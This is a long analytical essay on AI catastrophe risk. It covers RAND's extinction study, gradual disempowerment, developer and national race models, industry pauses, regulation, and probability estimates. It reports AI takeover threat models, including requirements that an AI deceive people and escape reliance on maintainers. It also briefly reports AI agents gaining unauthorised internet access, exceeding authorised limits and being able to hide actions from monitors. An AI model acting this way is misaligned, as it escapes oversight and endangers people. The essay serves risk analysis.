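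Vermeer and his colleagues couldn't show that engineered diseases were likely to cause extinction, but they couldn't rule it out. Vermeer thinks such diseases could probably be lethal enough. The main obstacle is that isolated communities would cut themselves off, so an AI system would have to find some other way to kill them.

The climate case was the most worrying. Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But some gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. It also says it is unclear how AI would help cause this.

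In Vermeer's summary, killing everyone would be very hard but isn't out of the question. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because however many scenarios fail, one convincing scenario would still refute the starting hypothesis. According to the report, an attacker could also combine several methods, so that no single one would have to kill everyone. Any survivors would then be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

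According to the report, an AI system would need four things to succeed:

1. the objective of causing human extinction
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't notice what it is doing
4. the ability to keep running without human maintainers

Vermeer says that an AI system would fail unless it had all four, but he finds it plausible that someone could build one that does, perhaps unintentionally. For now, AI's need for human maintainers is a serious obstacle, because a system that killed the people who run its power stations would lose its electricity long before it could kill everyone in the most remote places.

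The requirement of intent seems right for the three cases RAND examined, since hunting down the last survivors of a plague, for example, would have to be deliberate. But it is doubtful as a general rule. Barrat's farmers harm field mice without intending to. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review of possible causes, mentions the danger that new technology could unintentionally speed up environmental damage until the planet was uninhabitable. Machines that needed neither farmland nor breathable air might do this through their industries without wishing to kill anyone, if nobody could stop them.

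### What if people lose control first?

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation concerned with threats of human extinction, replied that RAND had overlooked the usual way of taking power by force, which is to kill enough people that the rest give up. In May 1940, the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' 9 million people, roughly one in 8,000, and the country surrendered. An AI system that gained control this way would then have unlimited time to cause extinction by whatever means it chose, in which case RAND tested the wrong step.

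The Observatory is right that gaining control would greatly change what an AI system could do. A system that already ruled the world would control factories and weapons and have little need to deceive anyone. It could spend a century building machines to replace its human maintainers. Even if the chance that it would get rid of people were only 0.1 percent each year, the chance over 1,000 years would be 63 percent.

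But a ruler with no reason to kill its subjects might leave them alone forever, and the yearly chance of it killing them would then be close to zero. The reply also assumes that the hardest part has already been done. Rotterdam shows that an attacker with an army already in the country can force a surrender with little further force. The Dutch got their country back five years later because Germany had failed to defeat the armies outside the Netherlands. A permanent loss of control to AI would have to happen almost everywhere, or leave the people outside it too weak to reverse it.

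Nobody has shown that an AI system could do either. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that that year's *International AI Safety Report* judged current systems incapable of making humanity lose control. They would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. They would also need access to real-world systems. The attack on Hugging Face shows that they can sometimes get such access without permission, but governing a country would require far more than breaking into a company's computers.

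RAND's study gives good reason to doubt that AI could exterminate humanity while people still ran the world and were fighting back, but little reassurance about what might happen centuries after they had lost control. The Observatory's reply makes extinction more plausible if people lose control, but provides very little evidence that they will.

### Would there be warning signs?

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by four AI researchers for the magazine Noema, argue that people would have plenty of opportunities to intervene. They say that when one species wipes out another, it does so by competing for resources, by hunting or by changing the environment. They saw AI doing none of these. People supply its electricity, chips and raw materials, so a superintelligent machine would presumably want to preserve humanity, much as people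 need the plants that produce their oxygen. The essay describes several "checkpoints" at which the danger would become more realistic:

- **Supply chains.** Machines would have to take over everything AI depends on, including mining, shipping, chip factories, power stations and the laying of internet cables. Richards and colleagues expected this to take a long time, because robotics was advancing much more slowly than software.
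- **Weapons.** A government would have to build weapons of mass destruction that AI could control by itself. They note that this would be dangerous even with an unintelligent system.
- **Data centres.** AI could do serious damage to the climate only if its use of energy grew enormously, and people decide whether to build the data centres.

These are sensible things to watch, and the point about supply chains matches RAND's requirement that AI survive without maintainers. But dependence protects only the people AI depends on. If ten million workers could keep the mines and power stations going, the other eight billion people would have no such protection. Dependence also doesn't prevent domination, since plantation owners depended completely on the people they enslaved.

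An example in the essay works against RAND's requirement of intent. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to wipe out three quarters of all species. Richards and colleagues use this to show that the more intelligent species doesn't always win, but it also shows that one form of life can cause a mass extinction without intelligence or intent.

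They consider the objection that a machine could manipulate people into building its power stations or firing its weapons. They propose training people and developing software to resist manipulation, as companies already do against fraudulent emails. Ordinary caution was enough for the software maintainer in the AISI incident, but it might not be enough against a system that could try the same trick on thousands of maintainers. A checkpoint is also useful only if somebody is willing to stop there, and the owner of a profitable automated mine has little reason to stop.

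Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, propose a stricter way of examining such scenarios. They break a catastrophe into a series of transitions:

1. Something hazardous that involves AI has serious effects in the real world.
2. The effects spread on a large scale.
3. People fail to stop them.
4. The result is a catastrophe for civilisation as a whole.
5. Attempts to preserve or rebuild what matters fail.
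6. The loss becomes permanent.

Each transition needs its own evidence. The attack on Hugging Face is good evidence that AI agents can do harm outside a test, much weaker evidence that the harm would spread through the economy, and no evidence that people would be unable to rebuild afterwards. Gulf News reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that a swarm of AI agents could soon take over much of the internet and cause billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, that supports the early steps, but anyone who argues that extinction would follow must still explain why people couldn't grow food without the internet.

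Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate the probability of extinction, and an estimate based on their list of six transitions could easily be wrong. Giving each transition a 50 percent chance and multiplying them yields about 1.6 percent, but the steps aren't independent. An AI system that had defeated every attempt to stop it would probably be good at preventing recovery too, so the last steps deserve much higher probabilities once the earlier ones have happened. People can also overestimate the probability, because each step follows naturally from the last and they forget how many there are.

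They also describe a gap between what AI can do and what people can control, written as *G* = *C*(AI) − *C*(control). The gap widens if AI's capabilities grow faster than people's ability to control them. That doesn't prove disaster is near, because the safeguards may have had room to spare. But even a constant gap may have been too wide from the start. Neither quantity has an agreed measure, so nobody can currently calculate *G*, and the formula is mainly a reminder that AI can outpace safeguards even while they improve.

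Sienicki and Sienicki describe a separate sequence that leads to permanent disempowerment and doesn't require a disaster. People transfer important decisions to AI, gradually lose their own influence, and eventually have no realistic way to regain it. Delegation alone isn't enough, because people who can still replace or overrule the system haven't lost control.

### When institutions stop needing people

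RAND experts have disagreed about whether AI threatens humanity's future. The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* reports that one, Kalra, called humans "an incredibly resilient species", while two others, Boudreaux and Alstott, pointed out that extinction isn't the only catastrophe AI could cause. Resilience is a good argument against extinction but not against disempowerment, since many peoples have survived centuries of foreign rule with little say in how they were governed.

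*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control without any attack. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles, companies and governments will have less reason to serve people.

Companies would replace workers with AI wherever it was cheaper or better, and later let it make investment and management decisions too. A company that refused would lose business to one that didn't. People would earn less, so producers would have less reason to make what people want and might find it more profitable to supply one another's machines.

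Governments would also depend less on their citizens. If human workers produce 60 percent of a country's output, a general strike would stop most of the economy, and no government could ignore it for long. If they produced only 2 percent, a strike would be a minor inconvenience. A government that drew its taxes from automated companies could more easily neglect its citizens, as some governments with large oil revenues do today. People might still have elections, but they would have lost one of the main ways of making a government respect the results. Meanwhile, AI would give the state more influence over what its citizens believed and did.

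The paper also makes the less familiar argument that culture could develop in ways that are bad for people if AI produces most of the stories, news and arguments they encounter. Until recently, people produced nearly all of these. A culture made mostly by AI could, for instance, exploit people's weaknesses to keep their attention. It could also make the other changes easier to accept. People who spent their days with friendly AI companions might come to believe that handing more decisions to AI was progress.

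Each of these changes can strengthen the others. People with little income can spend little on politics or culture, a government that doesn't need them is unlikely to protect their jobs, and a culture that favours AI discourages them from complaining. David Duvenaud, a co-author who used to lead a team at Anthropic, said in an August 2025 interview with Wiblin that this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what it was told. So solving alignment in the usual sense would not be enough.

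Kulveit and colleagues think disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction, because keeping people alive and well takes a lot of the world's resources. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one such path, in which AI takes people's jobs and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. But this path to extinction also needs a further argument, because a rich automated economy could feed everyone with a small share of its output. People would starve only if those in charge were unwilling to spend even that, or faced such fierce competition that they felt they couldn't spare it.

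### Would people let it happen?

80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, calls the problem potentially very important in its profile *Gradual disempowerment*, but notes that people disagree about how serious it is. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong page complained that the paper needed more concrete scenarios and more detail in its empirical claims. This seems right. Without a precise account of which powers people lose, in what order, and why they can't take them back, it is hard to distinguish the new danger from an old one. Even today, a large majority of citizens can't reliably get a particular data centre closed.

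Another objection is that people could live on what they own. If machines do all the work, their human shareholders will be rich, and governments can tax them to support everyone else. AI advisers could also help people invest. This would reduce the harm, but it depends on the state remaining willing to protect property and pay benefits. In a fully automated economy, almost everyone would be like a pensioner who may have nothing if she loses her pension, because they could not replace the lost income by working.

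*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises the stronger objection that somebody would still be in charge. AI might concentrate power in business owners, executives and officials, but it is hard to see why the few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies would give up their own power too. If their AI systems were obedient, they could notice the problem and stop competing.

Defenders of the paper reply that the people at the top may control less than they seem to. For example, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects taxes in the name of the British king, who can't decide how to spend them. But the history of the monarchy fits a violent takeover better than a gradual one. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and it took further revolutions to settle how much power the king would have.

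If the objection succeeds, it mostly changes who loses control. If fifty people kept control for ever, not all of humanity would be disempowered, but almost everyone would have as little influence as if machines had taken over. Preventing a few people from seizing power also calls for different safeguards from preventing machines from doing so.

A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* makes a more technical objection, that the problem would be solved by "corrigible" AI, which lets people correct it or shut it down. Corrigibility is valuable, but it removes only one of the obstacles to regaining control. If a company would go bankrupt without its AI system, being able to switch the system off is not much use.

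The most thorough criticism comes from Jedlička (2026), who objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks a society losing control would notice, argue about it and fight back. He quotes the historian Roland, who compares a new technology to an open door that people can decline to walk through. Beliefs about the future can also change it, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. So fear of AI might provoke a sudden upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", well before the machines were capable of taking over.

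He is surely right that people would resist. Whether they would succeed depends on how their ability to resist changes as they lose influence. Imagine that people start with 100 percent of the influence over their society and lose 5 percent of what remains each year. Resistance might win back a fixed 2 points a year, or it might win back only 2 percent of whatever influence people had left:

| Years | No resistance | Wins back 2 points a year | Wins back 2% of what remains |
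|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 28% | 57% | 47% |
| 50 | 8% | 45% | 22% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 40% | 5% |

With a fixed amount of resistance, people's influence levels off at 40 percent. If resistance weakens along with their influence, it only delays the loss. Nobody can measure influence this precisely, and real resistance would come in bursts. But Kulveit and colleagues have reason to expect resistance to weaken, since AI would make strikes, taxes and military service less important. Jedlička has reason to expect the opposite, since people often resist harder when they have more to lose.

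The two kinds of resistance also look fairly similar after 25 years, so a society might not know which it had until it was too late to do much about it. It could learn more by testing whether it can still reverse its decisions. For example, a government agency that had handed its work to AI could try doing that work without AI for a month.

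## Why would developers press on, and what restrains them?

People still run the companies that build AI, so they could stop if they chose to. Some openly fear what they are building. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) describes a warning about AI's imminent risks that Amodei published in January 2026, while running one of the leading developers.

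Amodei presses on partly because, according to Quartz, he also believes powerful AI can bring extraordinary gains in science, medicine and prosperity. The rules he proposed in January, such as transparency laws and limits on chip exports, would gain time without stopping progress.

People may also build what they fear because they think someone worse will build it first. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could produce an explosive chain reaction, and at first he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, add that he later left the Manhattan Project because he decided he had overestimated the German threat. Rotblat helped start something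 he considered a threat to mankind partly because he misjudged a rival, not because he was greedy or careless.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Once a team has lost, its precautions make no difference to the outcome.

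A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, *µ* and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Team A wants the best chance of winning without a disaster, which depends on what Team B does:

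| Team A's safety level | A's chance of success if B chooses 100% | A's chance of success if B chooses 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 54% | 20% |
| 50% | 44% | 25% |
| 40% | 37% | 24% |

If both teams take full precautions, each has a 50 percent chance of success and there is no risk of disaster. But A can do better by cutting its safety level to 80 percent, because it would then finish first 68 percent of the time. B has the same incentive. Both keep lowering their safety levels until they reach 50 percent, where neither can gain by changing its level again. Each team then has a 25 percent chance of success, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Both teams are worse off, even though both understood the risk.

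For *n* teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, the safety level settles at *µ*/(*e* × *n*), or at 1 if that is smaller. The formulas for better-informed teams are more complicated, but they give these chances of disaster:

| Situation | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
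| Five teams, *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *µ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *µ* = 4, *e* = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

More rivals usually make the race more dangerous. Less enmity makes it safer, and so does a larger *µ*, because cutting corners then makes less difference to who wins. Surprisingly, teams' knowledge of their own and each other's capabilities increases the danger. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close takes more risks to stay ahead.

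AI developers are probably closer to the right-hand column, since they publish test scores and release competing models within days of each other. This complicates transparency laws, because a company that has to publish how capable its models are also tells its rivals how much they need to catch up. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need. A law could require companies to publish their safety practices without revealing everything about their progress.

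The percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for AI. An enmity of 1 also seems too high for most companies. Anthropic's staff, for example, would presumably rather see OpenAI succeed than see everyone die. The model includes only one race, and it leaves out small accidents that might frighten the teams into slowing down and governments that could impose rules. It still shows that competition can produce a very dangerous result even when every team would prefer a safe one.

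*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied how people behave in a simplified version of such a race. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but added to a risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The researchers concluded that unsafe behaviour could come not only from attitudes to risk but also from early habits, the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind. However, reckless participants endangered only themselves. People might be more careful if a mistake could kill everyone, or less careful if they thought their rival would take the risk anyway.

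### The least cautious developer decides

Even developers who cared only about the common good could take too much risk. Bostrom and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose several people can each start a project, and each will do so only if it seems good for the world. A harmful project will still go ahead if just one of them overestimates its value by enough, and this becomes more likely as more people are able to start it.

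For example, suppose the true value of a project is −1, and each person's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Someone working alone has about a 16 percent chance of mistakenly thinking the project is good. With *N* people, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84^*N*, which is about 50 percent for four people, 82 percent for ten and 97 percent for twenty. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the first half of the nineteenth century. In 1859 Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, thinking they could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

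Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people become more reluctant to act alone. They calculate that when good and bad projects are equally common, each of two people should act only if the project's value seems to be above 0.54. With four people, the threshold should be 1. An earlier draft, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), suggests the simpler remedy of deferring to laws or other institutions that prevent one person from deciding for everyone. It points out that even letting the tallest person decide would lift the curse, though few people would accept the rule.

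An AI company could apply the principle by treating its rivals' caution as evidence. If four developers have decided that a certain kind of training is too dangerous, a fifth that considers it safe should suspect that it has made a mistake. This argument is weaker if the companies' errors aren't independent. The companies hire from the same small group of researchers and read the same papers, so a fifth company adds less risk than the formula suggests. But shared errors also make agreement less reassuring, because all five companies could be wrong for the same reason.

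*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to Bostrom and colleagues, objects that they concede the historical record doesn't support their principle. This is a good reason not to discourage dissent in general, since a society can abandon most new ideas if they turn out badly. It is a much weaker reason to reject caution about an AI system that nobody could switch off.

The curse also works in reverse when a plan needs everyone to cooperate, because any one member of the group can spoil it. A joint pause in AI development would have this problem. The developer that most underestimated the danger would be the most likely to start a risky project, and also to break an agreement not to start one.

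### Would it pay a country to race?

Countries, like companies, can race each other. Those who want the United States to race China to AGI often see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing isn't in a country's own interest, because it increases various risks, may bring smaller benefits than people expect and makes the other country more likely to race.

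Suppose a country values winning at 100, its rival's victory at 60 and a catastrophe at 0. If only the rival races, the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, so holding back is worth 48 (0.8 × 60). If the country joins the race and has an even chance of winning, the average value without a catastrophe is 80, so joining is better than holding back only if the risk of catastrophe stays below 40 percent. But if the rival's victory is worth nothing, joining is better at any risk short of certainty. The case for racing therefore depends heavily on how bad it would be to come second.

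*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) quotes a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI in order not to fall behind. The warning recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The paper separates three dangers of a race between the United States and China.

The country that starts the race might lose it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, co-author of the growth model that favours acceleration, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would be good for safety, because the United States could use part of it to work on alignment. The race model partly supports him. In that model, when all competitors know each other's capabilities, a leader that is far enough ahead takes full precautions. But this works only if the leader keeps its lead and wants to use it for safety. Rendall and colleagues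 doubt that the United States would want to, since the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern about alignment.

The second danger is war. A race could encourage countries to let AI make military decisions, perhaps including nuclear ones. The Soviet "dead hand" system for automating a nuclear launch is a precedent. AI capabilities are also much harder to count than missiles, so both sides might think they would win. A country that feared its rival was about to gain a permanent advantage might attack first. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. But Rendall and colleagues admit that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it's hard to imagine the United States or China bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centres over something that looks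 harmless.

The third danger is that both countries lose control of AI. A race would leave less time for alignment research and make the two countries less willing to share it. The race would also encourage secrecy, which would make public debate about the risks harder. The number of possible builders adds to this danger. A 2020 survey found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

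Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and note that the United States has allowed exports of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would make little sense if the two countries were racing. Public behaviour is weak evidence about secret plans, so they may be wrong. But if the United States races because it believes China already is, China may decide that it has to race too.

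### What the companies have done

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company dropped this pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The race model predicts this, since a leader with a close rival can't take full precautions without risking its lead. This is good evidence that a company with a reputation for caution won't necessarily stay cautious on its own.

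Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans. According to NDTV, he left before his shares vested. That makes it likely he meant what he said, but it doesn't show he was right.

There is also considerable evidence of restraint. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after a model gained unauthorised internet access, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

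These pauses delayed the companies' work, but they were not binding. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and told the public on 23 October. OpenAI decided by itself what counted as safe enough. METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this. A replacement for the shelved model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

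In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (August 2026) compared the situation to a Formula 1 race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and can't overtake. He acknowledged that the comparison's main weakness was that AI developers had no formal agreement to slow down. A racing driver can safely obey the flag because the stewards will punish anyone who doesn't.

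People in the industry have since tried to arrange something similar. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", publicly raised the idea of a slower pace, but an open letter can't bind its signatories. In September Amodei called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He committed Anthropic to the first step, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it. By December OpenAI had announced that it would allow at least some form of embedded evaluators (Mowshowitz, *AI #197*), though either company could still withdraw its promise.

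The clearest act of restraint so far came on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports CEO Dario Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model until at least January, although it hadn't had a security incident. According to *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026), Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to making them safe, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It had also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the delay. The pause will last longer if Amodei isn't satisfied with the progress on security by January.

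Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model for research on making better models. This would slow the feedback loop between AI and AI research only slightly. If each model takes about three months to train, the wait would lengthen each round by about 15 percent.

On the same day, OpenAI proposed capping how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence and raising the cap as safety methods improved. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) that OpenAI said its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it by giving up human control of the future. The statement is striking because OpenAI is trying to build superintelligence, but it leaves the company to judge whether its own work would give up that control.

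Slowing down may cost less than it seems. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), a Hungarian business report, says that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, only 27 percent of it to serve customers who brought in revenue. Much of the rest went to training, research and free users. A slower pace could therefore make Anthropic more profitable, at least until a competitor released something better. This makes the pause weaker evidence of self-sacrifice, but it also makes a longer one easier for shareholders to accept. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in its share offering eleven days before the announcement, so it had shareholders to consider.

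### What governments have done

President Trump has been clear about which side he is on. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in September 2026 CBS News reported his statement that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes". A few days later he signed an accord on AI safety with six technology companies. It is one of several official measures that now exist, and they differ a great deal in whether anyone has to obey them:

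| Measure | What it provides | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord (September 2026) | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | No. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it |
| US-China dialogue (September 2026) | A channel for reporting AI incidents, and further talks | No. Neither country has agreed to any limit on development |
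| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks | Yes, with fines. But a July 2026 amendment postponed separate duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties to California's | Yes, from 1 January 2027 |

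The laws that bind companies mostly require them to assess and disclose risks. None limits how fast a company may improve its models. A $1 million fine is also tiny compared with what Anthropic raised in November, though a company that broke the law might worry more about its reputation.

Amodei now wants federal legislation that would go much further. According to UA.News, companies would have to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, and a regulator could ban the release of a model that was too dangerous. He argues only a law can ensure that everyone complies. Both the race model and the unilateralist's curse suggest this remedy, because a law that applies to every developer removes most of the advantage of being reckless. However, a federal law would not reach some developers in other countries. Lotz adds that politicians in Washington are still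 debating whether federal rules should override those of the states. Amodei thinks a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

"Weakly restrained" would now be a fairer description than "unrestrained." By the end of 2026, at least two leading companies had delayed work because they weren't sure they could control their systems. But this restraint depends mostly on those companies continuing to want it, and Anthropic's change of policy in February shows how quickly a company can drop a promise.

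### When has restraint worked before?

In 1974 a group of biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people met at Asilomar the following February and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for more dangerous experiments. The pause was short, and scientists knew roughly what they had to do to end it. The US government paid for much of the research, so in 1976 its National Institutes of Health could make the safety rules a condition of funding. AI developers could hold a similar meeting fairly easily, but they rely mainly on private money, so no government agency can control them by withholding grants.

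The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a less encouraging example. It bans biological weapons but has no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. The treaty has probably worked better elsewhere partly because germs are hard to aim and can infect the attacker's own people, so many governments gave up little by renouncing them. An AI agreement without inspections would be harder to uphold, because everyone expects AI to be extremely useful.

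Reproductive human cloning is perhaps the most successful case of restraint. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys about twenty years later, but nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a human baby. Many countries ban it, but no binding worldwide treaty does. Most people find the idea repugnant, few would pay for it, and a country that cloned people first would gain no power over the others. None of these restraints applies to AI. Public opinion could turn against superintelligence, but the money and the military benefits would remain.

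Nuclear testing is a better comparison, because the countries involved were rivals and believed they had a lot to lose. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where the others could detect an explosion. They continued to test underground, where detection was harder. A complete ban, drawn up in 1996, has never entered into force. Even so, North Korea was the only country to carry out a confirmed nuclear test in the 25 years after 1998. By then the established nuclear powers had data from hundreds of earlier tests and could use computer simulations, so they gave up much less by stopping than they would have in 1963.

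Frontier AI shares some of the features that helped nuclear arms control. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and they need huge data centres and advanced chips that are hard to hide. This may not last. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware. AI also has no obvious equivalent of a bomb test, which either happens or doesn't. It improves gradually, and outsiders may not know what a company has trained. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has published figures for how well its models predict text and has suggested using them to help pace development. A shared measure would help if someone other than OpenAI could check it.

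Some proposals would put advanced AI research under an international monopoly. They resemble the plans for international control of atomic energy that failed in 1946, and Rendall and colleagues expect some of the same obstacles. They think cooperation on safety research has a better chance, because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligent machine. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Each country was safer if the other's weapons had good locks, but both kept building more weapons.

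## How probable is the catastrophe, and what are the estimates worth?

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity could survive, one of which is a lasting international ban on more powerful AI. They treat the probability of catastrophe, often called "P(doom)", as the chance that none of the four happens. Most calculations of the risk, like Carlsmith's, instead multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to disaster.

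### Four ways to live through it

- In a technical plateau, the science is too hard, and nobody ever builds AI powerful enough to destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this, partly because AI may help to improve AI. They add that millions of systems no cleverer than people could be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and controlled weapons.
- In a cultural plateau, people ban the research. The ban might cover only systems more powerful than today's, or it might go as far as outlawing programming languages. It would have to last for thousands of years, although every country would be tempted to cheat.
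- In the alignment story, powerful AI exists but its goals keep it from destroying people. The difficulty is that AI and people may want the same resources, and that people plan to keep AI under control, which gives it a reason to oppose them.
- In the oversight story, some systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect them and switch them off. Every way of doing this relies on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch.

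Cappelen and colleagues compare these to slices of Swiss cheese, which let a danger through only where all the holes line up. They multiply the chance that the first story fails by the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. Here are the results for five imaginary people, with the chance each gives to a story if the earlier ones have failed:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Catastrophe |
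|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist thinks catastrophe is 6,561 times as likely as the strong optimist does, because their estimates differ ninefold at each of four stages and these differences multiply. The paper wrongly says that the optimist thinks *survival* is 6,561 times as likely, when the ratio for survival is about three. The paper also miscalculates the risk for a hesitant pessimist, who gives each story a 5 to 25 percent chance. It puts the risk between 24 and 81 percent, but the lower figure should be 32 percent (0.75^4).

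Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's numbers and conclude that the risk is significant, "at least 5%". Suppose someone is 80 percent confident of a plateau. That leaves a 20 percent chance of extremely powerful AI, so to keep the total risk below 5 percent, she has to be more than 75 percent confident that alignment or oversight would then work. They consider this quite a strong attitude, but it isn't eccentric, since Carlsmith's original numbers implied about 90 percent confidence that people would avoid catastrophe if there were strong incentives to build such systems.

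The 5 percent also covers more than extinction. Cappelen and colleagues include a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices, and they consider a period of a few thousand years. If the risk were constant, 5 percent over 3,000 years would be about 1 in 58,000 per year, or less than 0.2 percent per century. Someone could accept their whole argument and still think such a catastrophe is unlikely in her grandchildren's lifetimes.

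Their case against oversight depends mostly on the long period. They expect safety methods to fall behind new capabilities from time to time, even if safety is usually ahead, and they think the risks from these episodes will eventually add up to a high probability of disaster. But as with technological risk in general, whether they do depends on how quickly the episodes become rarer or milder.

### The same sum, with different answers

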